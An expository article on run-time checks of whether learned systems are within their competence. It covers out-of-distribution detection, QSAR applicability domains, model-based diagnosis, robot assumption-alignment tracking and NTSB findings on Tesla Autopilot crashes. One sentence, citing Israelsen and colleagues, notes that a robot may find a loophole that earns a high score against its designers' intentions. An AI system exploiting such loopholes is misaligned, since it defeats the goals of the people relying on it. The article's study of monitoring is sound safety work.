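# Explicit world models and rules as checks on whether a learned system is within its competence

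## What it means for a learned system to be outside its competence, and how an explicit check can show it

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that tells cyclists from pedestrians, developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Image classifiers, robot controllers, weather models and chatbots are all made in roughly this way. A system's competence is the range of situations in which it performs to a stated standard, such as fewer than one wrong label in a hundred. Outside that range it still produces an answer, usually in the same format and often with the same apparent confidence, and nothing in the answer shows that the system is outside its competence.

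One way to tell whether a learned system is within its competence is to check the assumptions its developers made. An assumption is something they took to be true of the world, the sensors, the hardware or the outputs when they built the system, such as that the camera sits level, that two cars never occupy the same spot, or that the vehicle is in Germany. A person can write an assumption down as part of an explicit world model or as a rule. An explicit world model is a description of how some part of the world behaves, which people can read and a machine can test against observations. A rule is a statement that every acceptable input, output or action must satisfy. A check tests one assumption or rule on a particular input, output or stretch of behaviour. A monitor is the component that runs checks while the system operates. The fallback is whatever takes over when a check finds a violation,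 and it may be a simpler controller, a slower solver, a person, or a refusal to answer.

### Why a trained model gives no warning

The last layer of a classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses produces one raw score, or logit, for each category. A standard formula called the softmax converts these scores into shares that add up to 100%. The share of category *i* is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all categories, where *z* stands for the raw scores. If the classifier is shown a lorry and the raw scores happen to be 6, 1 and 0, the shares are 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%, so it labels the lorry a cat. The formula leaves no share for "none of these", and training did not push the scores for lorries in any direction, since the training pictures contained no lorries.

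Engineers use the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that every input belongs to one of the known categories. Ordinary testing doesn't expose this assumption. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually split one large dataset into training and test parts, so a good test score predicts performance on more data from the same source. The score no longer applies when a robot meets different weather or unfamiliar objects, and deep networks often make confident mistakes in those conditions.

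The categories are only one of the unstated assumptions behind a test score. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) list others in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*: plentiful and representative data, conditions that don't change between calibration and use, inputs that nobody has tampered with, and working hardware. They argue that these assumptions tend to fail together when the stakes are high. For example, a damage-assessment system might encounter a new kind of disaster while the sensor that photographs it is broken.

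### Scoring how unusual an input looks

The usual remedy is a statistical detector that scores how unlike the training data each input is and rejects inputs beyond a threshold. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the methods mainly by whether they may modify or retrain the model. Among the methods that train a model on familiar data alone, some use a model that has learned to reconstruct familiar data, and measure how much its reconstruction differs from the input. Others estimate how probable the input is under the distribution of the training data, compute a score from the classifier's logits, or measure the input's distance from a stored typical representative of each category.

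All of these scores measure resemblance or confidence, and none of them contains a statement about what must be true. Suppose a pedestrian appears to have moved forty metres since the previous video frame, a tenth of a second ago. Each frame looks like an ordinary picture of a street, so a detector that scores frames one at a time has no basis for rejecting either. Checking the movement against a written limit on how fast people can move would reveal the problem.

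The scores are unreliable even as measures of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on a classifier's uncertainty wrongly treat uncertainty about the label as a sign that the input is new. A classifier can be unsure which of two labels fits a blurred picture of a familiar animal, yet give the lorry above 99%. Detectors that use distance between internal features have a similar flaw, because a large distance can have causes other than a new kind of input. The researchers find that larger models and more data don't remove these errors, which come from scoring the wrong quantity.

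An operator who wants fewer wrong answers needs a monitor that catches errors, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably do that. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging a monitor by the incorrect predictions it discards, and they warn that very good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety. A model's region of competence is the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model may succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs like them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that the training set itself often contains examples that the finished classifier gets wrong. Competence therefore depends on both the model and the standard of accuracy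 it must meet, and an input's similarity to the training data is only a rough indicator of it.

Evidence is also a problem, and it seems the most awkward one for anyone who must defend a system before a regulator. A detector of this kind learns which inputs are in scope, but nobody can supply a representative sample of everything out of scope. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that developers can measure how often such a detector rejects in-scope inputs, and can rank detectors on datasets, but cannot justify an absolute figure for how many out-of-scope cases it will catch.

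### Writing the assumption down

The same work contrasts this with a simple location check. Suppose a component is meant for use only in Germany, driving abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope use, and the vehicle can tell it is abroad in 99% of those cases. The check then catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope use. These figures are illustrative, and a real safety argument would have to support both inputs with data and expert opinion, but that could be done. The check cannot detect the other half of out-of-scope use, which happens within Germany. For example, it would not flag a blizzard in Munich, whether or not the component can cope with snow.

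Putting knowledge in the form of rules is not enough to provide such a check. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used hand-written rules, yet *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) complained that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations". Its example is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and that scored on a par with specialists when used as intended. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then because the diarrhoea also needs treatment. MYCIN did have a crude input check, which returned "unrecognized response" for the name of a bacterium missing from its database, but cholera passed it. MYCIN lacked a condition of use, such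 as "a physician is looking after the rest of the patient", and its rules could not express one because they had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not for doctors or death.

Chemical regulators rely on models that predict a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its chemical structure (quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs). In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed on five things that should accompany any such model, including "a defined domain of applicability". OECD (2004) explains that these models are simplifications, reliable only for certain types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) defines this domain, which is in effect the model's area of competence, as the space of structures and responses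 in which the model predicts with a given reliability.

Under the 2023 framework, assessors should also examine predictions one by one, because a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. If a substance lies clearly outside the domain, the assessor should set the prediction aside unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as that no laboratory can run the experiment. In one of the framework's examples, a model's domain consists of ranges for some physicochemical values, and its documentation says that it covers only certain classes of organic chemicals. The documentation rules out a substance from any other class, even if all its values fall within range. For the many cases near the boundary, assessors make a broader judgement of reliability. The framework also notes that a narrower domain generally improves performance but leaves more substances without a usable prediction.

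Checks can cover a model's inputs, its outputs or its behaviour over time. An input check covers the conditions under which the model runs, such as place, speed, light and the health of the sensors. For an automated vehicle, the stated conditions under which it is designed to drive itself are called its operational design domain. An output check compares the model's answer with something that must hold. In one example from a survey by Rahman and colleagues, a laser scanner finds the edges of the road from the geometry of nearby points, and a monitor compares them with the area that a camera network has labelled as road. A check on behaviour over time needs a series of answers. In another system from the survey, software tracks each detected object from frame to frame, and a track that breaks off suggests that the detector has missed an object still in view. Most checks on pictures or text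 also need grounding, the step that turns pixels or words into the terms of the rule, and this is often done by a learned model that can itself be outside its competence.

European aviation guidance adds the model's internal representation of the situation as another place to check. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses the risk that an image looks valid and yields a confident estimate even though the internal features on which the estimate normally depends are absent. It proposes discarding the prediction in that case.

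When a check finds a violation, the mildest response is to flag or withhold the output. The monitor can also hand control to a fallback, which Rahman and colleagues describe as a less capable but safe system, a human operator or a fail-safe mode. Alternatively, software can alter the output until it complies. This keeps the system running but removes the evidence of a problem. If a model predicts that 104% of a population will fall ill and the software trims this to 100%, the new figure satisfies the rule only because the software forced it to. Whatever produced the 104% is still there and may also be producing wrong figures below 100%.

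### What an alarm proves

If several assumptions together imply a reading of 12, and the reading is 10, then at least one of the assumptions is false. Researchers on model-based diagnosis worked out in the 1980s what follows from this. The standard example, from *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), is a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. For the chosen inputs, each multiplier should output 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. The engineer measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

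The output of 10 means that at least one of A1, M1 and M2 is faulty. The second output rules out M2 as the only faulty part, because if M2 alone were faulty and gave 4, A2 would also give 10, and it doesn't. Four minimal explanations remain: A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 and M2 together, or M2 and M3 together. The engineer's most informative next measurement is the output of M1, which distinguishes between the two single-part explanations.

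A correct reading proves much less than a wrong one, because faults can cancel out. If M2 delivers 4 and M3 delivers 8, both parts are broken, but the second output is still the correct 12. de Kleer and Williams also allow for a faulty part that happens to work on the inputs at hand. Reiter's general theory, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), defines a diagnosis as a smallest set of components such that, if those are abnormal and all the others normal, the description of the system is consistent with the observation. When the observation is consistent with every component being normal, that set is empty. Reiter takes this to mean that there is no reason to suspect a fault, which is much weaker than a reason to believe that there is none.

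When a check fires on a learned system, the fault may lie with the system or with the check. The model may have erred, a sensor may be dirty, the world may have changed since the designers wrote the assumption down, or the rule may have been wrong from the start. For example, one of Reiter's sample rules puts a normal adult heart rate between 70 and 90 beats a minute, which a healthy marathon runner with a resting pulse of 50 violates. Troubleshooters presume that the circuit diagram is right and look for the broken part, while scientists trust what they observe and correct the description, but a monitor can't safely presume either.

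Diagnosis is also coarser for a learned system. An engineer can open the circuit and measure M1 because it has a job and a specification, which the parts of a neural network generally lack. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, wrote that the hard problems involve devices that change over time, that aren't simple, and whose parts fail in ways nobody has hypothesised. An alarm may therefore point to the network, the camera or the rule, but rarely to anything more specific.

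Shakhovska and colleagues argue briefly that a clean record before deployment can prove little. They compare a reliable model with a copy that also responds to an input that is zero in all the certification data. Any test of predictions on those data gives identical results for both, but the copy goes wrong once the input stops being zero in use. They constructed this case and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such an input. The argument limits what testers can certify in advance, not what a monitor can notice later. A run-time check that the input is still zero would fire on the first violation, but only if somebody had written that assumption down.

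### How much a check is worth in numbers

A check can flag a correct output or pass a wrong one, so its value depends on how often it does each. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and a check flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones. It then catches 300 of the 500 wrong outputs, misses 200, and raises 95 false alarms among the 9,500 correct ones. About 76% of the 395 flagged outputs are wrong. Among the 9,605 that pass, the error rate is about 2.1%, down from 5% before the check.

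This check misses two errors in five but more than halves the error rate among the outputs that pass, and it requires withholding or re-examining about 4% of all outputs. Passing is informative only to the extent that wrong outputs fail more often than right ones. If both failed equally often, the error rate among the outputs that pass would stay at 5%.

These results depend on the 5%. The same check does very different work in other surroundings:

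| Wrong among all outputs | Outputs flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 76% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 96% | 14.8% |

The top row shows a good system in familiar conditions. Three alarms in four are false, and an operator may learn to ignore them. In the bottom row the system is outside its competence. Nearly every alarm is now right, but an output that passes is about seven times as likely to be wrong as it was at 5%, so an operator who still quotes the 2.1% is badly misled. The rise in the alarm rate, from 4% to almost 19%, is the useful signal. The table is still optimistic because it holds the 60% and the 1% fixed, and developers measured those under particular conditions too. A check that caught most of the old errors may miss a new kind.

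### What a usable check has to specify

The assumption "the camera works" is too vague to run as a check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act physically, lists what each monitored condition needs: the assumption itself, the signal that bears on it and how often that signal updates, the threshold at which the assumption counts as lost, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. For a delivery robot, the assumption might be that the camera supplies current pictures. The monitor would read the time stamp on each frame, thirty times a second, and treat three consecutive frames older than a fifth of a second as a violation. The robot would then slow to walking pace within half a second, and a named remote operator would have to clear the fault before it could speed up again.

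An alarm that comes after the last moment for safe action protects no one, but this deadline is easy to leave out. To work it out, the designer has to decide what the robot should do when the alarm comes. Stopping can do harm if the robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for a safe state suited to the task, such as setting the load down or retreating slowly. A reduced mode used as a fallback needs stated limits of its own, because it too is competent only under some conditions. A person can serve as the fallback only with information about the hazard and enough time to use it, which rules people out for most collisions and losses of balance.

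Some violations build up slowly. A robot that replans more and more often, or whose grip gets a little worse each week, may never cross a threshold on any single occasion even as its safety margin shrinks, so the rule for loss of validity sometimes has to refer to a trend. Monitors can also fail by running on stale data, using a wrong threshold, losing their connection or sending the operator too many alerts, and the designers have to specify what happens then. For the most dangerous failures, the survey recommends protection on the robot itself that keeps working when the central monitor or the network connection doesn't.

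## A navigation robot that checks its designers' assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking predicts whether a robot will finish its task in time, based on which of its designers' assumptions currently hold. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze to its charger before a deadline. The robot can spin on the spot or move straight ahead. An overhead camera covers the whole maze, and another sensor detects when the robot is on the charging pad. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) refined the method and tested it on two more systems, one of them a real robot arm.

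Three conventional programs drive the maze robot. A mapper locates the robot, the charger and the obstacles in each camera image, a planner searches the resulting map for a path, and a controller turns the path into wheel commands. The only learned part of the system is the predictor, which turns the results of the checks into a forecast.

### Listing and checking the assumptions

The designers went through the three programs and wrote down what each one needed to be true, and what it should then produce:

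| Program | Assumptions about its inputs and surroundings | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Images are current, with the right colours and little noise or distortion. The camera is in its expected place and points straight down. Only the robot is blue and only the charger is red. The robot, the charger and all obstacles are visible. | A consistent and accurate map |
| Planner | The robot has the expected size and shape. Nothing else moves. A path exists, and 1,500 rounds of search are enough to find it. All open ground is equally easy to cross. | A path whose length stays consistent |
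| Controller | The wheels respond to commands. The robot spins and drives at the expected speeds, and moves straight when told to. | The robot moves as expected |

They then wrote a checker for almost every entry, more than twenty in all. Each checker returns true or false at every time step. Some, such as a check for image noise, can run before the robot moves, but others, such as a check that the robot drives straight, can run only while it is driving. The alignment profile is the record of all the results over time.

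### From violations to a predicted arrival time

A violated assumption doesn't settle whether the robot will be late, since slight camera noise may cost it nothing. The second step of the method estimates the delay. It starts from a nominal estimate of the completion time, which applies when every assumption holds:

*t* + 4*n* + 1.2*d*/*v*

Here *t* is the time elapsed in seconds, *n* the number of straight segments in the planned path, *d* the length of that path and *v* the robot's assumed top speed. The robot needs about four seconds to turn at each segment, and the factor 1.2 allows for small corrections of heading. Gautam and colleagues took both figures from runs under normal conditions. If the robot has been driving for 30 seconds and has five segments and 100 metres to go, at an assumed top speed of 5 metres per second, the remaining time is 20 + 24 = 44 seconds, so the trip should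 take 74 seconds in total.

The predictor corrects this figure using similar moments from past runs, many of which the designers had deliberately disturbed. It first smooths each checker's results, setting the new value to 0.3 times the old value plus 0.7 times the latest result. It then measures the distance between the present moment and each stored one by summing the differences across all the checkers. The full version also adds weighted differences in average speed and in the share of the distance covered. The predictor bases its correction on the 15 nearest stored moments, several of which may come from the same run.

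Each stored moment carries a multiplier, η, which records how much longer that run took than its nominal estimate. The 2022 version multiplied the whole estimate by η, including the time already elapsed. Cao and colleagues apply it only to the time remaining, which makes more sense because the elapsed time is known:

*t* + η(4*n* + 1.2*d*/*v*)

With η = 2, the robot in the example arrives after 30 + 2 × 44 = 118 seconds. Each of the 15 neighbours gives one such arrival time, and closer neighbours get more weight. The predicted probability of success is the share of the total weight held by neighbours whose arrival times meet the deadline.

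### Results in four mazes

Gautam and colleagues made 41 simulated runs in each of four mazes, with deadlines between 60 and 300 seconds. In the disturbed runs they combined a camera fault (noise or lens distortion) with a wheel fault (a sideways bias or a changed speed). The number of violations per unit time correlated strongly with completion time, at r = 0.778, 0.874, 0.802 and 0.890 in the four mazes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The worst delays are understated because the simulator stopped every run at 400 seconds. The designers had a checker for every feature they altered, so these correlations describe faults they had anticipated.

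The researchers trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on the other two. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The assumption checks separated successful runs from failed ones reasonably well from the start of a run. A predictor that used only speed and progress did worse early on but caught up later. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results overall. Early warning matters most in practice because an operator can still abandon the run or send another robot.

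After 10% of the run, every subset of checkers that the researchers tried gave similarly good predictions, so fewer checkers would have done almost as well. The camera checkers alone predicted well with relatively little code. Small subsets seem to work because one problem often violates several checks. Camera noise often set off the wheel checks too, presumably because the robot's measured position jumped about. This overlap helps prediction but makes alarms harder to interpret, because a camera fault may set off a wheel alarm.

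### A robot with damaged wheels

If the wheels begin to pull moderately to one side, the check that the robot moves straight fails, and the check on its expected movements fails soon afterwards as the robot strays from the path. The profile now resembles those of past runs with drifting wheels. Those runs took longer than their nominal estimates, so their multipliers make the predicted arrival later and lower the probability of success.

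Cao and colleagues tried a harsher version of this. After 60 seconds of normal operation, they gave the wheels at least twice the strongest bias in the training runs, so the robot circled whenever it tried to drive straight. The checkers detected the violations, but the predictor kept forecasting success for a long time. It always finds 15 neighbours, however poor the match, and these came from runs with much milder faults. The true-or-false format probably made things worse, since "moves straight" is equally false for a slight drift and a circle. The learned predictor was outside its competence even though the explicit checks worked, so an operator would have learned more from the individual alarms than from the forecast.

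The forecast did much better when the sudden fault was familiar. With camera noise inside the training range, the prediction based on assumption checks fell immediately, while the one based on progress took far longer because the robot had done so well in the first minute.

### A grid maze and a robot arm

In the second case study, a simulated robot moves between the cells of a grid, using a plan that may be based on a wrong model of the world. Cao and colleagues trained the predictor on cases where at most one feature of that model was wrong and tested it on cases where two were. The predictor began making good forecasts later than in the first study, because this robot senses only its immediate surroundings.

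In one run, new walls appeared at step 15, and a checker detected them at step 16. The forecast dropped for two steps and then recovered, since the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From step 29 the robot hit walls frequently, but nobody had written a checker for the assumption that it wouldn't, so the forecast based on assumption checks didn't respond until step 36. A running count of collisions revealed the problem sooner. Cao and colleagues call such counts progress checkers and use them as a backup, because slow progress can reveal a violated assumption that nobody listed.

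The third system was a Sawyer robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. In one test, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker for a stationary world should have fired, but it malfunctioned, and the forecast from assumption checks remained favourable. The progress checkers detected the failure within 30 to 40 seconds. In another run, a slight change in the light set off the brightness checker and a checker for the state of the table. All the blocks were still visible, and the training runs had included such cases, so the forecast stayed high. The arm finished in just under a minute. Because the forecast was based on the whole profile of checks, it avoided a false alarm that a single check would have caused.

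In all three studies, a violated assumption changes only the forecast, and the robot continues as before. *AlegAATr the Bandit* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2023) describes a program that uses such forecasts to choose what to do next. The program has several strategies for repeated games, each with its own assumptions, such as that the other player is willing to cooperate. Every round, it checks these assumptions and follows the strategy with the best predicted payoff. When an opponent that had always defected began to reward cooperation in round 11, the forecasts changed at once and the program started to cooperate.

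### Predicting when the forecast is wrong

The damaged wheels suggest a further safeguard, a model that predicts whether the forecast is right. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich built one, which they called second-level assessment, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*. It uses a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that the forecast is correct from four numbers: the average distance to the nearest past samples, the probability attached to the forecast, the fraction of the predicted time already used, and the fraction of the task completed.

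The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a robot succeeds in 60% of the runs given an 80% chance of success, the gap is 20 percentage points.

| Model | Maze: area under curve | Maze: calibration error | Arm: area under curve | Arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
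| Original forecast with extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The areas aren't strictly comparable, because the forecast separates successes from failures, while the second-level model separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. A standard recalibration formula also did as well on calibration as the second-level model (0.7% and 1.8%). The second-level model is more useful for picking out individual forecasts that deserve distrust, especially for the arm, where the original forecast was poor.

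It is unclear whether the method would have caught the damaged wheels, because the researchers split one dataset into training and test parts and reported no separate test on a new kind of fault. Distance to past samples was a weak guide by itself, with an area under the curve of only 0.606 in the maze. The distance might also stay small for an extreme drift if the checkers return the same results as they do for a mild one.

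### The assumptions that nobody lists or checks

Gautam and colleagues wrote no checker for the camera's position and angle because writing one was too difficult. Cao and colleagues left out a calibration check for the arm's camera for the same reason. Other checks may detect the effects of a camera error. If somebody hung the maze camera too high, the robot would seem to cover less ground, and the speed check would probably fire. The engineer would then start by inspecting the wheels instead of the camera.

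Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object to listing assumptions at all. They argue that the number of assumptions for a sophisticated system in the real world can be "staggeringly large", and that checking them could take more computation than making the decisions themselves. Designers also can't know beforehand which assumptions will matter. A robot may succeed by luck even when an assumption is violated, or it may find a loophole that earns a high score against its designers' intentions without violating any listed assumption.

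The maze robot's three programs took about 1,100 lines of code, while the checkers and the predictor took more than 2,700, which gives some support to the worry that checking assumptions takes too much work. Cao and colleagues accept that a complete list of assumptions may be infeasible, but they argue that a well-chosen subset can be enough, that progress checkers cover some of the gaps, and that widely used robot software could come with a list of its assumptions and ready-made checkers. The experiment only weakly supports the claim that a subset can be enough, because the same people chose the faults and wrote the checkers. Software can derive the assumptions from a proof that a controller is safe, but only where such a proof exists.

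Israelsen and colleagues offer an alternative, factorized machine self-confidence, mainly for robots that plan with an explicit probabilistic model of their actions and rewards. It scores five factors:

- whether the robot's goal matches what the user wanted
- whether its model fits the world
- whether its planning method is good enough for the task
- whether the likely outcomes are acceptable
- how well it has done on similar tasks before

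They have worked out how to compute only the scores for planning quality and likely outcomes.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot simulates its task 100 times to calculate an outcome score. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how far the good results lie above a threshold with how far the bad ones fall below it. The user reads a statement such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

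This spares designers from checking each assumption separately, but the simulations omit whatever the robot's model omits. If the model has no ice in it, all 100 simulated robots drive on dry ground. The score for model fit is supposed to detect such omissions, but it is one of the three scores that still lack a worked-out computation. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) partly remedy this with a program that statistically compares observations with the model's predictions during the task and recomputes the outcome assessment when the two diverge. They tested it on a simulated delivery. The comparison can reveal that the model is wrong even if nobody has listed the reason, but a new simulation with the same faulty model may still mislead.

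### Robot monitors in 2026

Several of the newest robot monitors are learned and need no list of assumptions. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports detecting 15 of 18 failures while a real robot packed reels, with no false triggers of its recovery routine in 40 trials. *ReAP* (2026) evaluates each proposed movement before the robot makes it. On three real tasks, including folding cloth, it averaged 0.804 on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising failures and successes. Its developers first had to collect successful and failed runs of each task. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a model that processes images and text judges from video whether the robot is failing. Its instructions include the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot is hard to distinguish from a stuck one.

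These figures come from different tasks, so they are weak evidence on whether learned monitors beat written checks. A learned alarm doesn't normally identify a violated assumption, so it gives an engineer less to act on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single monitoring method detects every failure. It also notes that false alarms are hard to count, because if a person steps in and the robot then succeeds, the success doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

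Language models that control robots can also use written assumptions. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) generate a plain-text description of a robot's body, sensors and software, and mark anything they can't establish as "unknown". For example, the description states that a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as instructed. It lists whether the robot still holds the object as unknown, because the robot has no sensor for that. A language model reads the description before writing the robot's control program, and revises its checks when a run exposes an unsupported assumption.

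With the description, the language model took 50 minutes to produce a program that passed an independent test. Without it, the model had not achieved a successful grasp after 110 minutes. The comparison used only one simulated run per condition and measured success in building a working program, not in recognising tasks beyond the robot's abilities.

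## Automated vehicles that may drive only under stated conditions

Carmakers publish some of their assumptions because drivers and regulators need to know them. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, calls on carmakers to define each system's operational design domain, using conditions such as road type, region, weather, light, speed and traffic. The standard ISO 34503 (2023) gives them a common way to describe a domain, with conditions sorted into fixed scenery such as roads and junctions, the environment, and moving elements such as other vehicles.

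J3016 also ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. From Level 3 up, the system doesn't rely on a driver's constant supervision, and a robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat. A domain limits only where and when a car drives itself, while traffic law governs how it should behave there, for instance around a stopped school bus.

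### From a written condition to a check

Suppose a domain is defined as "divided highway, no cross traffic, dry road, below 70 mph". Speed is easy to check because every car measures its own. To check the type of road, software matches the car's satellite position to a stretch of road on a digital map and looks up its class. This check is only as reliable as the map, but it can show minutes in advance that the divided stretch is about to end, which leaves time to hand over control.

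"No cross traffic" can mean that the road has no junctions or driveways, which can be checked on a map, or that nothing is crossing at this moment, which has to be checked with the car's sensors. The second check fails whenever the sensors miss a crossing vehicle, so the map check is safer for a car that detects crossing traffic poorly.

An ordinary car has no sensor for the grip of the road ahead, so its software has to infer whether the road is dry enough from indirect signs such as the wipers, the outside temperature or a wheel that slips under braking. The slipping wheel is the best evidence of the three, but it comes when the car is already on the slippery stretch. Some conditions leave no signal at all, such as oil around the next bend or a driver who is facing forwards and thinking about something else.

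Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, shows how unevenly a manufacturer can turn written conditions into checks. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the software of 2016 in detail in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017):

| Condition | Signal available to the car | What the software did |
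|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat belt fastened | Buckle | Refused to start Autopilot without it |
| Lane markings visible | Camera | Withheld automatic steering without them |
| Speed limit known | Position, road data, camera reading signs | Capped the cruising speed at 45 mph if the limit was unknown |
| Driver attentive | Turning force on the steering wheel | Issued warnings, and finally stopped the car |
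| Road with limited access | Position and road data | Allowed Autopilot anyway |
| Road dry | Indirect signs only | Left the matter to the owner's manual |

A limited-access road is one that traffic can join or leave only by ramps. The car had the data to check whether it was on such a road, but the software did not enforce this condition.

### Learning a domain from signals that the car has

A list of conditions that designers write in advance may not match the conditions in which the system works. In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose learning the domain from the system's behaviour instead. A simulator runs the driving system under many conditions and records which runs stayed safe. A learning procedure then builds a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to leave its domain, using only signals available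 on the road. The procedure searches further simulations for wrong predictions and uses them to improve the monitor.

An invented example shows why it matters whether a condition is monitorable. Suppose a lane-keeping system makes 1,000 simulated trips in rain and leaves its lane on 60 of them. The simulator records the water depth on every metre of road, but the car has no measurement of it. The car can detect its wiper speed, and the wipers ran at full speed on 200 of the trips, including 45 of the 60 failures. A monitor based on the wipers alone would catch 75% of the failures but also interrupt 155 trips that would have gone well.

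Adding another signal, such as the contrast of the lane markings, might improve both figures. But if two trips produce identical signals and only one goes wrong, no monitor that relies on those signals can tell them apart, however much data the engineers collect. They then have to add a sensor, accept the failures or give up that part of the domain. The learned boundary also inherits the simulator's errors, such as simulated rain that degrades the camera image less than real rain does.

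### Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged was travelling at 74 mph on US-27A near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing vehicles, and had told drivers in the manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. US-27A has a central median, but other roads cross it.

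The software did classify roads, though by a looser standard than the manual's. It treated US-27A as a "preferred" road, apparently because of the median, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. It classed the road where the driver began his trip as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, but the only restriction there was a cap of 5 mph above the posted limit. The manual's wording was little help either, since US-27A is arguably a highway and very few owners read the manual, as board member Christopher Hart pointed out.

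That left the driver as the main safeguard, and the check on him was weak. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. He received seven visual warnings, and touching the wheel was enough to restart the warning sequence. The NTSB concluded that force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

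The board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add safeguards limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so. Tesla had updated its software in September 2016 so that warnings came sooner and their timing depended on the type of road. A driver who needed three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

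A very similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 at Delray Beach, Florida, when a Tesla Model 3 at 69 mph drove under a lorry crossing the highway. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reported 34 side roads and driveways along the surrounding five miles. The driver had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed the first warning was due after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile of travel. Even a working driver-attention alarm was therefore far too slow for this crash, but a check on the type of road could have prevented Autopilot from starting.

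Tesla never officially answered the recommendation on restricting use. The other five manufacturers did, and the board rated their responses acceptable. During another investigation, Tesla told the board that domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control.

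This position is coherent because a Level 2 system makes the driver responsible for supervision. But it depends entirely on drivers supervising well, and the NTSB cites its own investigations and other research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. The position is also hard to reconcile with a manual that names the roads on which drivers should use the system. If attentive drivers do not need the limit, it matters mainly for inattentive drivers, who are the least likely to apply it.

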